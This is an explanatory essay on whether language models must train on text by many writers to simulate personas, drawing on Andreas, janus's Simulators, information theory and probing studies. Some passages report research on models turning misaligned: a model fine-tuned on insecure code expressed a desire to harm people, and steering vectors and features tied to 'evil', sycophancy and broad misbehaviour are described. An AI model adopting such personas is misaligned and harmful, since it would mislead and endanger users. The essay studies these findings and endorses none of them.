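# Do language models need text by many writers in order to simulate personas?

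## What it means for a language model to simulate a writer

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that developers first train to predict ordinary writing. After this first stage, a model can already continue a legal contract roughly as a lawyer would and an angry forum post roughly as its poster would. Developers do not normally label the training text with who wrote each document or what that person was like. Researchers disagree about how models gain this ability without such labels, and in particular about whether the training text has to come from many different people.

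### Next-token prediction and base models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any passage, it outputs a probability for every token that could follow. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as simply this conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next in each passage more probable. This reduces the average of −log p over the corpus, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The value of −log p is about 0.7 when that probability is one half and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. To generate text, the program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the passage and repeats.

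A language model can reduce its prediction error by using anything in the earlier text that helps to predict the later text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a multiplication problem followed by the start of a worked solution, which a model can continue accurately only if it can carry out the steps. The paper also notes that modeling the goals, temperaments and writing habits of the people in a forum discussion helps to predict the next post.

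A model that has gone through only this stage is called a base model. Developers usually follow it with post-training, which uses dialogues between a user and an assistant to make the model answer helpfully and in a consistent voice. Post-training makes it harder to tell what the model learned from the corpus alone, so most of the relevant evidence comes from base models.

Base models need no instructions to continue a text. In *Narrative Flattening* (2026), the base version of OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion weights, was given the openings of 3,500 human-written stories and continued them. The tuned versions had to be told to write only story text, with no commentary or preamble. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of texts from many genres and found the same difference. The base models continued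 the texts, but the tuned models tended to treat them as problems to solve, and would answer questions in them, summarise them or rate them.

### The observation to be explained

The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in janus's essay *Simulators* (2022), compared GPT-3, an early large model, to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models' writing resembles people's. They took conversations from Reddit and from two collections of people's chats with AI systems, removed the last human turn, and had base models and their tuned counterparts write eight replacements for each. They scored the results with MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely two collections of text overlap. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, while the tuned models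 scored substantially lower and varied less from one attempt to the next.

This is good evidence that base models cover the range of human voices. It is weaker evidence that they fit the voice to the conversation, because MAUVE compares the two collections as wholes. A program that ignored the conversation and returned a random human reply from elsewhere on Reddit would also score well.

Milička and his co-authors used a design that comes closer, comparing a model's continuation of each text with the rest of the original. They measured six dimensions of English style, such as narrative against non-narrative, and some models reproduced the original style very closely. According to a companion paper, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), base models generally did better than tuned ones. But human writers drift in style between the first and second parts of a text, so "the same voice" is an imprecise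 standard. The benchmark also averages signed differences, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

Kang and his co-authors also offer a way to describe what a base model would have to do. Let c be the conversation so far, u the next thing said, and z the state of the speaker: beliefs, emotions, goals. The text never states z outright, which makes it a latent variable. The probability of u is then

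p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The term p(z | c) is the posterior, the probability of each possible speaker given c. The formula weights what each speaker would say next by that probability.

Suppose a corpus has two equally common writers, a physician and a novelist, and a passage opens with "The patient presented with", a phrase the physician uses ten times as often as the novelist. The probability that the physician wrote the passage rises from 1/2 to 10/11. If the physician follows the phrase with "acute" 20% of the time and the novelist 1% of the time, the best prediction is that "acute" comes next with a probability of about 18%. A predictor that didn't use the opening to tell the writers apart would assign it 10.5% and have a higher training loss.

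The passage rarely identifies exactly one writer. Kang and colleagues point out that a few demographic facts fit a very large number of people. A model can therefore continue the same short description as two different people without making an error.

The formula is an identity of probability theory, so it holds whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to z. A model could in principle give the right probability for "acute" from memorised word sequences alone, so good predictions are not enough to show that it infers who is writing.

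### Three tests for simulation

A language model simulates a writer when it infers from a passage what kind of writer produced it and continues as that writer would. Researchers can check for this with three tests, for inference, imitation and control. Andreas claims that models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text, which corresponds to the inference test, and that these representations then influence what the models write, which corresponds to the control test.

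For the inference test, a researcher records the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a passage. The researcher then trains a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the writer from those activations. If the probe succeeds on passages it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the writer. The main hazard is that the probe may be detecting the topic instead. If one writer in the corpus always wrote about ships, a probe that detects ships will appear to detect the writer, so a careful researcher uses passages by the same writer on several subjects or holds some subjects back for testing. Even a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information.

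The imitation test judges a model by its output, which should match the writer's style and the beliefs and aims that the passage implies. Andreas quotes a failure from a version of GPT-3 in which the narrator has never eaten grilled cheese before the mother's death but, two sentences later, remembers her always making it. The sentences are grammatical, but no writer with coherent beliefs would have produced them together. A model's knowledge can also make its imitation less accurate. Kang and colleagues report that it is hard for models to "unknow" things, and that when they imitate less knowledgeable people, they usually make the typical mistakes less often than those people do.

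Imitation is weak evidence that a model simulates a writer when the training corpus has only one writer. The model may reproduce that writer perfectly because it learned a single voice and never had to choose between voices. Imitation is a meaningful test only when more than one writer could have produced the passage, or when the passage's writer was not in the training data.

To show control, a researcher must change the inferred writer and check whether the output changes to match. Rewriting the passage is one way to do this, but new words alter many things at once. Editing the activations directly is more informative because the passage stays the same. Marks and colleagues review two lines of work that do this. Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy, and pushing the activations along one of these directions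 produced the corresponding behaviour. Lu and colleagues (2025) found an "Assistant Axis" with helpful, professional character types near one end, and steering a model toward the other end appeared to make it lose its identity as an AI assistant. The same axis was present in the base models, before any assistant training.

These results make it plausible that large models pass some version of both the inference and control tests. However, the results concern broad traits and character types, not the identity of unlabelled writers. The models' training text also varied in almost every respect at once, so it is impossible to tell which kind of variety was responsible for the results.

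### Narrow, homogeneous and synthetic corpora

Researchers have to train models on restricted corpora to isolate the cause. They can restrict a corpus in at least three ways, and discussions of the subject often don't distinguish between them.

A corpus that is narrow, meaning limited in topic or form, can still have many writers. Records of chess games are about as narrow as text can be, since they consist of moves, but they come from many players with different strengths and habits. Product reviews are less narrow, though they are short and share a purpose, and their writers disagree about whether the product is good.

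The documents in a homogeneous corpus all come from one writer or one generating process. One novelist's collected works are homogeneous in this sense, even if the books are about sea voyages, lawsuits and marriages. A heterogeneous corpus comes from many writers or processes.

A synthetic corpus is one that a language model or another program generated. It can be heterogeneous. Andreas, for example, wrote a program that produced a toy encyclopedia by three types of author with conflicting beliefs. A corpus written by people isn't necessarily heterogeneous either, as the novelist shows. Collections such as TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories by language models, are harder to classify. One model may have written a given collection, but that model learned from many human writers and can produce more than one voice. Whether we count it as one writer or many affects what we can conclude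 from such a corpus.

If a model trained on synthetic children's stories is poor at adopting a new voice, the cause could be the stories' small vocabulary and narrow range of subjects, the uniformity of their source, or some peculiarity of machine-written text. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare models whose training text differs in only one of these ways.

The same difficulty affects ordinary base models to some degree. Milička and colleagues caution that recent ones, including Llama and Mistral, may have been trained on the output of other language models. They treat davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, as relatively free of such output.

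### Writers and characters

A writer is the source of a document, and a character is a person depicted inside it. The two can know and want different things. Marks and colleagues gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the finished story, David secretly pursues the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. They argue that to write this, the model has to represent what Linda wants and does not know, what David wants and hides, and the intentions of the story's implicit author, who knows about David's plan all along. *Simulators* describes fictional characters as "at least implicitly puppeteered by a virtual author".

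In an example from Andreas, produced using a tuned version of GPT-3, a character holds a false belief that the writer does not share. Pat, who has never seen the demonstration before, watches a bowling ball and a leaf dropped in a vacuum chamber and predicts that the ball will land first. The prediction is followed by an explanation of why it is wrong.

A model that can write in many voices therefore need not have learned from many writers. One playwright can create a jealous husband, a pedant and a drunk, and a model trained on the plays might learn to switch between them. A scene with three speakers looks much like a forum thread with three participants, even though one person wrote the whole scene. The word "persona" covers both cases, since it means a recognisable pattern of traits from any source, whether a writer, a group of writers or a character. Finding personas in a model therefore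 does not show which kind of source they came from.

### The question and three answers

There are three views on whether a model has to learn from text by many writers before it can simulate one. The first is that it does, because a mixture of unlabelled writers makes it useful for the model to work out who is writing. This view builds on Andreas's account of how models come to represent the people behind a text. The second is that learning to predict any corpus is enough, in line with janus's definition of a simulator as any model trained to predict its data, whatever the type of data. The third is that the answer depends mainly on how the variation is structured. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) argue in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that a model can infer a persona only if the writers who belong to it have features in common, so a corpus with many writers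 but no shared patterns would not be enough.

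## The view that simulation requires text by many writers

According to the first view, training on text by many writers rewards a model for inferring a document's source. The average of many writers is a poor guide to what any one of them will write next, so the model predicts better if it treats the earlier part of a document as evidence about who wrote it. If every document came from the same writer, training would not reward this inference.

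The case for this view rests on a small experiment by Andreas and a short piece of probability theory. Andreas argues only that text by many writers can teach a model to infer who is writing. Most of the view's difficulties come from its stronger claim that a model needs such text.

### An encyclopedia by three types of writer

Andreas imagined a small world and a list of simple statements about it, such as "cats are mammals". A-type writers believe one set of statements and B-type writers believe a different set. O-type writers believe every statement in both sets, even those that contradict each other. A committee with equal numbers of each type writes an encyclopedia about this world. Each article has a single writer, who fills it with statements he or she believes.

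He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a language model on them. The model was a 512-dimensional LSTM, a neural network that reads one token at a time and summarizes the text so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. The training data marked where each article began and ended but did not identify its author.

The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, so a model that learned only how common each statement is would write self-contradictory articles too. If the A and B sets were the same size and shared no statements, such a model would pick from each set half the time, and only about one in 500 of its ten-statement articles would stay within a single set. When Andreas sampled articles from his trained model, 31% were consistent with an A-type writer, 33% with a B-type writer and 36% only with an O-type writer. The committee itself would produce about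 a third of each. The model had evidently learned to continue an article as the same type of writer would.

He then checked whether the model represented the writer internally. He trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token of each article, and it recovered the writer's type with 98% accuracy on held-out articles. This may be as accurate as any probe could be, because an O-type writer will sometimes list five statements from the same set by chance, and the article then looks exactly like the work of an A-type or B-type writer. If each statement counts as one token and the two sets are equal in size and don't overlap, this happens in one article in 48, which limits the accuracy to about 98%.

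For the control test, he replaced the model's initial hidden state with the average of its hidden states on A-type articles. The model then produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text the rest of the time. The hidden state therefore affected what the model wrote, in addition to carrying information about the writer.

The model contradicts itself from one article to the next, so Andreas does not conclude that it is an A-type writer or that it has its own beliefs about the toy world. He argues that when a corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, we should expect a model to represent beliefs only for the individual writer it is currently modeling.

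The experiment is good evidence that a mixture of unlabelled writers can be enough, but it is not evidence that a mixture is necessary, because no comparison model was trained on a single type of writer. Such a model would not be a fair comparison in this toy world anyway. If every writer were O-type, each statement would be an independent draw from the same list, so the first nine statements in an article would not help the model predict the tenth. The model would have nothing to infer from them, whether about the writer or anything else. A fair comparison needs a single writer whose articles differ from each other in some consistent way.

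The experiment also varies the types of writer, not the number of people. Three people would produce the same encyclopedia as three thousand, provided that each of the three types wrote a third of the articles.

### Incoherent corpora and coherent documents

Andreas uses the encyclopedia to answer an objection to language models. Earlier critics had argued that models cannot learn purposeful communication from web text, partly because the text has no coherent viewpoint. Andreas agrees that the web as a whole is incoherent, but points out that most individual documents are coherent, at least locally. A person wrote each one at a particular moment, with a particular state of mind and goal. On this account, disagreement between documents is useful because it makes the source of a document worth identifying.

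Andreas describes how such a corpus comes about using the belief-desire-intention model, a standard account of action from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Each person comes from a population and has certain beliefs and desires, which lead them to form an intention to communicate something and then to produce an utterance. The corpus contains only the utterances. But the beliefs, desires and intentions shaped them, so Andreas expects a model to develop internal representations of all three, much as models learn grammatical structure from unparsed sentences.

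One of his examples goes beyond the encyclopedia and gives the best reason to think that a corpus needs many writers, not just more than one. A model generating a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are" happens to draw "sentient" as the next word. To continue plausibly, it has to predict what else a person who thinks rutabagas are sentient would believe, although hardly anyone in the corpus thinks so. A model with three types of writer in its corpus could simply learn three lists of beliefs. But to continue as an unfamiliar writer, it must have learned which beliefs and habits tend to go together, and it is hard to see how it could learn this from two or three people.

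Larger models also adjust to the writer that a prompt suggests. Andreas cites a study by Lin and colleagues (2022), who wrote questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were true. When the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought carefully about them, the figure rose to 58%, and when the prompt contained conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%. None of the prompts gave information about the test questions. The result fits the view that the model was choosing among kinds of writer, but the model was trained on an ordinary mixed corpus, so the result cannot show which kind of variety in the corpus mattered.

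Andreas also acknowledges that his account of the web is a simplification, since some text comes from automated processes and some has no particular communicative purpose. He adds that hidden variables are hard to learn without labels. Programs designed to discover grammar from unlabelled sentences often settled on the wrong structure, and a few dozen labelled examples improved the results dramatically. A language model may therefore not learn to infer the writer, even if doing so would be useful. Andreas suggests that a small number of documents with notes on their authors' beliefs and goals might help language models in the same way that labelled examples helped the grammar programs.

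### What it is worth to infer the writer

The probability theory behind this view weights each writer's likely next word by the posterior probability of that writer. If z stands for the writer of a document, then

p(next | text) = Σ p(z | text) · p(next | text, z)

where the sum runs over all the writers in the corpus. With only one writer in the corpus, that writer has a posterior probability of 1 before the first word and after every later word. The sum then has a single term, and the model has nothing to find out about who is writing.

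Suppose a barrister and a blogger each write half of the documents in a corpus. When choosing between "while" and "whilst", the barrister picks "whilst" with probability 0.9 and the blogger with probability 0.1. For a given writer, each choice is independent of the others. At the start of a document, the best prediction for "whilst" is 0.5. After one "whilst", the probability that the barrister is writing rises to 0.9, and the prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If a single writer had written the whole corpus, picking "whilst" half the time and independently each time, the prediction would stay at 0.5.

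| Uses of "whilst" so far | Probability of the barrister | Next prediction with two writers | Next prediction with one writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

"Whilst" is equally common in both corpora. A model that used only this overall frequency would always predict 0.5, which is the best possible prediction for the single writer but a poor one for the barrister and the blogger.

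If we measure loss with base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and a model that gives two options equal probability loses one bit per choice. Over ten choices, a model that ignores the earlier text therefore loses 10 bits. A model given the writer's identity from the start would lose about 0.47 bits per choice, or 4.7 in total.

Knowing the writer therefore saves 0.53 bits per choice. This quantity is the mutual information between the writer Z and a single choice X₁, which mathematicians write as I(Z; X₁). It measures how much one of them reveals about the other. But a model doesn't know the writer at the start, and it predicts badly while it is finding out. Let H stand for entropy, the average loss of the best possible predictor. Because the choices are independent once the writer is known,

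H(X₁…ₙ) = n · H(X₁ | Z) + I(Z; X₁…ₙ)

The last term is the cost of finding out who is writing. A model that ignores the earlier text loses n · H(X₁), so inferring the writer saves

n · I(Z; X₁) − I(Z; X₁…ₙ)

With ten choices, this is 10 × 0.53 minus about 1.0, or 4.3 bits, so the loss falls from 10 bits to 5.7. In a corpus by a single writer, Z has only one possible value, so both terms are zero and the loss does not fall.

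The saving is also zero for the first choice in any corpus, because the model has no earlier text to use. It then grows with the length of the document, while the information needed to identify the writer has an upper limit of one bit for two equally common writers and about 20 bits for a million. Consistent differences between writers are therefore worth learning in long documents, even when the corpus has an enormous number of writers.

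The saving depends heavily on how different the writers are. If the barrister picked "whilst" with probability 0.55 and the blogger with probability 0.45, inferring the writer would save only about 0.003 bits over ten choices. Telling apart a million writers this similar would improve a model's predictions much less than telling apart the original pair.

These figures describe an ideal predictor, and a real network might fall short. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, give some evidence that networks can come close in simple cases. They calculated how fast an ideal predictor's loss should fall as it reads further into sequences from several artificial sources, then trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on those sequences. The transformers' loss at each position approached the calculated curve.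 For tosses of a biased coin the curve is flat, as it is for the single writer above, because earlier tosses do not help predict later ones.

Riechers and colleagues find that this adaptation to context is especially rich when the training data is non-ergodic. In their examples, each sequence comes from one of several separate sources and never switches to another. A corpus by many writers has this structure if each document has a single author. Riechers and colleagues also cite work showing that several kinds of network represent the probabilities of the source's hidden states in their activations. These findings make it more plausible that a model would infer the writer rather than just make predictions that look as if it had.

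### Why the variable need not be the writer

The calculation assumes that Z stays the same throughout a document and affects the choice of words, but not that Z is a person. Xie and colleagues, for instance, use similar mathematics to explain in-context learning, with a latent concept in place of the writer. Treating Z as the writer is therefore the weak step in the argument that simulation requires text by many writers.

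Suppose that the barrister writes the whole corpus but is in a formal mood for half of the documents. She picks "whilst" with probability 0.9 in a formal mood and 0.1 otherwise. This corpus is statistically identical to the one by the barrister and the blogger. A training algorithm receives only the text, so it cannot tell the two corpora apart, and inferring the mood saves the same 4.3 bits. The argument is right that the posterior over writers never changes, but the text still changes the posterior over moods.

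The same is true of the encyclopedia. If a single debating coach had written all 10,000 articles, arguing for side A in a third of them, for side B in another third and for both at once in the rest, the text would be the same, and so would the results of the probe and the control test. The model learned to infer which of three sets of statements an article drew on, but it was Andreas who specified that these sets belonged to different people.

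Riechers and colleagues illustrate non-ergodic data with a mixture of two subjects, Harry Potter and Willy Wonka. One person could write about both. They also show that a model can benefit from inferring the hidden variable of a single source, even when that variable changes within a sequence. Their "Even process" produces 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s between two 0s is always even. To predict the next symbol, a model has to track whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. Its loss therefore falls as it reads more of the sequence, although there is only one source and the hidden variable is nothing like a person.

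Ordinary text also contains impersonal hidden variables of this kind. Andreas describes work by Li and colleagues (2021) on language models that processed simple laboratory protocols. When the researchers edited a model's representation of a beaker to make the beaker empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out. Andreas treats this as a case of representing an agent's beliefs, but the beaker's contents are also a fact about the scene, which a model would need to track no matter who was describing it.

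A defender of the view can reply that the writer's identity affects vocabulary, spelling, knowledge, opinions and aims, whereas a change of mood affects few of these. The barrister knows the same law whether she writes formally or informally. A model trained on her work might learn to recognise formality but would have little opportunity to learn how a flat-earther's opinions fit together. This is a good reason to expect a corpus by many writers to teach a model to simulate a wider range of people.

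However, the reply turns a mathematical claim into an empirical one about how much a single writer's work varies. A playwright or novelist whose characters differ enough could supply much of the variety that many writers would.

Counting every mood or narrator as a separate writer would save the strict claim only by making it true by definition. A novelist's collected works would then count as text by many writers, and no one could use the claim to decide which corpora to avoid. The count would also be arbitrary, since two writers with two moods each could just as well be counted as four writers.

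The mathematics supports the narrower conclusion that inferring anything from context does not improve a model's predictions if the documents in its corpus do not differ in any lasting way and nothing within them depends on what came before. Almost no real text meets these conditions, even when one person wrote all of it.

### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the persona selection model, an account that relies on diverse training text. In it, Marks and colleagues propose that a language model learns to simulate many personas during its initial training on text. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character that answers users.

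Marks and colleagues state this in terms of probabilities. Initial training gives the model a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about the Assistant, for example that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example, made up of an input and a response, raises the probability of hypotheses on which the Assistant would give that response and lowers the probability of the others. The result is still a distribution, so the persona can vary with the conversation. The reasoning is the same as with the barrister and the blogger, except that the evidence is training examples instead of words in a passage.

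This would explain some otherwise strange results. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, claiming, for example, that the United States had 38 states. In another experiment, a model trained to write insecure code for simple tasks went on to express a desire to harm people. According to Marks and colleagues, the model infers what kind of person would behave as the examples show. It can do this only if it has already learned from its corpus which traits go together.

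The bird names are the more convincing case, because obsolete names are strong evidence of an earlier period. Insecure code is more ambiguous because many people write it out of carelessness, so the same theory could have explained a model that merely became less competent. But evidence from inside such models suggests that they draw on personas from their training data. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that strongly controls this kind of broad misbehaviour. The feature is also active when the model processes quotations from "morally questionable characters" in ordinary documents.

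Marks and colleagues do not claim that simulation requires diverse text. They treat the diversity of the corpus as a fact about how developers currently train models. They list five things that their model does not assert, but none is about this diversity. The five concern how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains, whether post-training can teach new abilities, and how consistent, continuous and accurate the simulation is.

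According to Anthropic's summary, an accurate enough predictor "must learn to simulate the human-like characters appearing in text". But this claim concerns what good prediction requires when the corpus already contains such characters. It leaves open what a model would learn from a corpus with very few of them, or from one in which a single person had written all of them. Marks and colleagues write that a model first learns to simulate personas during its initial training, but they do not try to isolate which property of the text is responsible.

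Marks and colleagues still include diversity in their explanation. They argue that models learn during initial training to represent "a large and diverse space of agents" with different goals and circumstances. This makes persona simulation flexible, and post-training can reuse it instead of building an assistant's behaviour from nothing. By that reasoning, a model trained on a more uniform corpus would have fewer personas to draw on, although they do not discuss such a model.

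The personas that Marks and colleagues describe include real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems, as well as writers. They recommend that developers generate stories about AI systems that behave admirably and add them to the training text, so that the Assistant has better examples. They cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the initial training text led to a worse-behaved assistant, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI led to a better-behaved one. This is evidence that the characters in a corpus affect which personas a model adopts. It does not show that the stories need many authors, and one model could generate them all.

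## The view that next-token prediction is enough on any corpus

In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus defines a simulator as any model that learned by predicting parts of its data from other parts, with no human labels. The data can be prose, computer code, pixels or positions in a game, and it does not matter who wrote it or what type of network the model uses. By this definition, a model trained on one novelist's books is as much a simulator as a model trained on the whole web. More varied data would change only what the model simulates.

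### The simulation objective

janus calls the goal of this training the simulation objective. A model meets it by giving the right probability to everything that could come next. Anyone can then run the model forward by generating one item after another.

The training loss rewards correct probabilities. Suppose a writer follows "good" with "morning" 70% of the time. A model that gives "morning" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.88 bits. At 50% the loss would be 1 bit, and at 90% it would be 1.10. Statisticians call this kind of loss a proper scoring rule because predicting the true probability always gives the lowest average loss.

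The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

A model that gets every next-token probability right therefore generates each possible document with the same probability as the process that produced the corpus. This argument does not depend on the number of writers.

The strict version of the definition excludes image generators trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Such a generator can avoid whatever it draws badly. janus mentions one that always drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands. A next-token predictor cannot avoid hard passages, because the corpus determines what it has to predict.

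Supporters of the view often compare language models to weather models. A transformer trained on weather records learns to simulate weather phenomena, including cyclones, although the records have no writer in the relevant sense. A cyclone is like a persona, since both are patterns that form, last for a while and disappear. janus calls these patterns simulacra and compares the model itself to the laws of physics. By this analogy, a persona's failure to answer a question doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

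The weather example shows that one process, the Earth's atmosphere, can give a model many different things to simulate. But meeting the definition of a simulator guarantees little about what a model can simulate. A model trained only on records of calm days would still be a simulator, even though it would have had no chance to learn about cyclones.

### What remains to be inferred about a single writer

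The best argument against requiring many writers is that one person's writing varies a great deal, and not only in mood. The same woman may write a complaint to her landlord, a eulogy and a detective story. Each has an aim and a genre that affect it throughout, and the detective story also has its own characters.

This can be put in terms of mutual information. Let A be the author of a document and S everything else that lasts through it, such as its genre and aim. What the text reveals about the two together is

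I(A, S; X₁…ₙ) = I(A; X₁…ₙ) + I(S; X₁…ₙ | A)

With a single writer, the first term on the right is zero. The second term, the information the text gives about S once the author is known, can still be large. Riechers and colleagues describe a similar hierarchy, in which a model narrows down a text's language, then its genre, its author and its attitude. If every text has the same author, the model still has to work out the genre and the attitude.

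Several people can also write in a single voice. In *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, ryan_greenblatt (2023) gave an OpenAI model the start of a news story in which John McCain is seen bartending at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, he estimated the model was about 90% sure the story came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. He presumes it could not tell which *Onion* writer had written it. If so, the model had inferred a publication and its house style, which many people share.

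Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence that a single source can teach a model to infer hidden variables, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a transformer on strings of the letters A, B and C, all produced by one random process that moved between three hidden states. An ideal observer reading such a string assigns a probability to each state being the current one. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each set of beliefs is a point in a triangle, and for this process the points form a fractal.

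The researchers fitted a linear map from the model's activations to these beliefs, and the map reproduced the fractal. It still worked when they fitted it on only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which beliefs were paired with which inputs, so the method probably would not find a fractal in just any set of activations.

A second process produced two random bits followed by a third that depended on both. For this process, some beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but to different predictions further ahead. The transformer represented these beliefs differently. The distances between its internal representations correlated more closely with the distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95) than with the distances between the next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

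These models pass a small version of the inference test after training on a single source. But the hidden states have no goals or opinions, so the result doesn't show how much a model could learn about people from one person's writing.

How many personas a model could learn from one writer's text depends on the writer. The Portuguese poet Fernando Pessoa wrote under several names, each with its own biography, style and outlook, and his collected works might teach a model to distinguish several poets. Most writers vary less, especially in what their characters know. A novelist can invent a surgeon who is braver than she is, but the surgeon will know only as much surgery as the novelist does. We should therefore expect a model trained on her books to learn to infer temperament and motive much better than expertise.

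### Does low loss mean that the model runs a simulation?

Some readers of *Simulators* objected that a model can predict text well without simulating the process that produced it. One of their examples is a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer probably chose the primes and multiplied them. A language model reads the product first, so it would have to factor the number to predict the rest. The writer never did that, so re-enacting the writer's thoughts would not help. The critics expect much of what a large model does to be ordinary problem-solving of this kind.

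Defenders reply that the claim is about the model's outputs. The text so far is the state of the simulation, and the model supplies the rule for producing the next state. The growing text simulates a person writing, however the network computes each step.

I think this reply succeeds, but it makes the claim much weaker. As the critics point out, many systems produce a sequence one step at a time. Google DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero explores possible games move by move, and calling it a simulator explains little about it. Defenders answer that AlphaZero, given the first 20 moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, can't be expected to continue like him, because its training rewarded winning. A model trained to predict human games might do so. But if its corpus contained only Carlsen's games, it would continue everyone's openings like Carlsen, so the example works best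 for a corpus with many players.

An experiment on planetary orbits supports the critics' point about what happens inside a model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate planets orbiting stars and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions. It predicted orbits accurately even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the force acting on a planet. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have generalised well from these examples, but this model's predicted forces followed a nonsensical law that changed depending on which data the researchers used. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study of the cause, the failure persisted even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

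Kepler predicted orbits accurately using ellipses before Newton explained them with forces, so the model may have learned something closer to Kepler's account. Similarly, a model might continue a barrister's documents very well without having learned her legal knowledge in a form it could apply to a new task.

This doesn't contradict the findings on hidden states. Shai and colleagues tested whether a model's activations carry certain information, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model uses a certain structure when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues note that when several descriptions of the state can be recovered from a model's activations, a probe cannot show which one the model uses.

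Even the claim about outputs holds exactly only for a perfect predictor. ryan_greenblatt imagines a model whose vocabulary includes an extra token that never appears in the corpus. The model gives this token a probability of 1% at every step, which raises the loss by only about 0.01 per token. But a 1,000-token text generated by the model will almost certainly contain the extra token. After that, the model could write anything without further affecting its training loss, because no training document contains the token.

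The example is contrived, and he does not suggest that ordinary training produces such a model. He points out that real models often get stuck repeating themselves over long stretches, which human writers rarely do, though he is not confident that this has the same cause. His argument shows that a low average loss cannot replace checking what a model writes.

### Two meanings of "simulate"

Part of the disagreement about whether many writers are necessary is only about what "simulate" means. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*, a blog post about janus's essay, distinguishes two meanings. A physics program simulates events by working out what follows under physical law. But simulating can also mean pretending, as when a model completes a romance novel by writing as a romance author would. Training on any corpus can give a model a rule for working out what comes next, which is all the first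 meaning requires. Someone who thinks simulation requires many writers usually has the second meaning in mind, and can accept everything janus says about the training objective.

The two sides would also accept different tests of simulation. For janus, the main test is imitation, because the better a model meets the simulation objective, the harder its output is to distinguish from the training data. A model trained on one novelist passes if its new chapters read like hers. Those who think many writers are necessary would not count this as simulating a writer, since the model has learned only one.

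They would also want evidence that the model infers who is writing and uses that inference, because they claim it does both. A defender of janus's definition can welcome successful results from probing a model or editing its activations but does not need them, and failures would not refute a claim about outputs. The defender does need the output to respond correctly when someone changes the passage, because the simulation objective covers every passage that the corpus makes possible.

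### Giving the model another writer's passage

The disagreement matters when a model trained on one writer has to continue a passage by someone else. If a model must be trained on text by many writers to learn to infer who is writing, this one should treat the passage as if the writer it was trained on had written it in a particular mood, or drift back into her usual voice.

janus's definition does not clearly predict anything different. The model runs forward what it learned from its corpus, and that corpus came from one person. Suppose it has perfectly learned the barrister with two moods, who strongly prefers "whilst" when formal and "while" when informal. It then reads a long document by a stranger who picks each word half the time, at random. The model treats every surplus of "whilst" as a sign of formality and every surplus of "while" as a sign of informality, so its predictions swing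 between about 0.9 and 0.1. Its average loss approaches 1.74 bits per choice. A model that ignored the earlier text would lose only 1 bit.

If the corpus had also included writers like the stranger, an ideal predictor would eventually recognise the pattern, and its loss would fall towards 1 bit. More varied data changes what the model simulates, as janus's view implies, but in this example that change determines whether the model can follow a new person.

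The simulation objective does not define the probability of the next word after a passage that the barrister would never have written. That probability is the probability of the passage with the word added, divided by the probability of the passage, and both are zero. janus acknowledges that many different rules can fit a limited set of training data equally well and differ on everything else. A real model's predictions after such a passage depend on its architecture and training.

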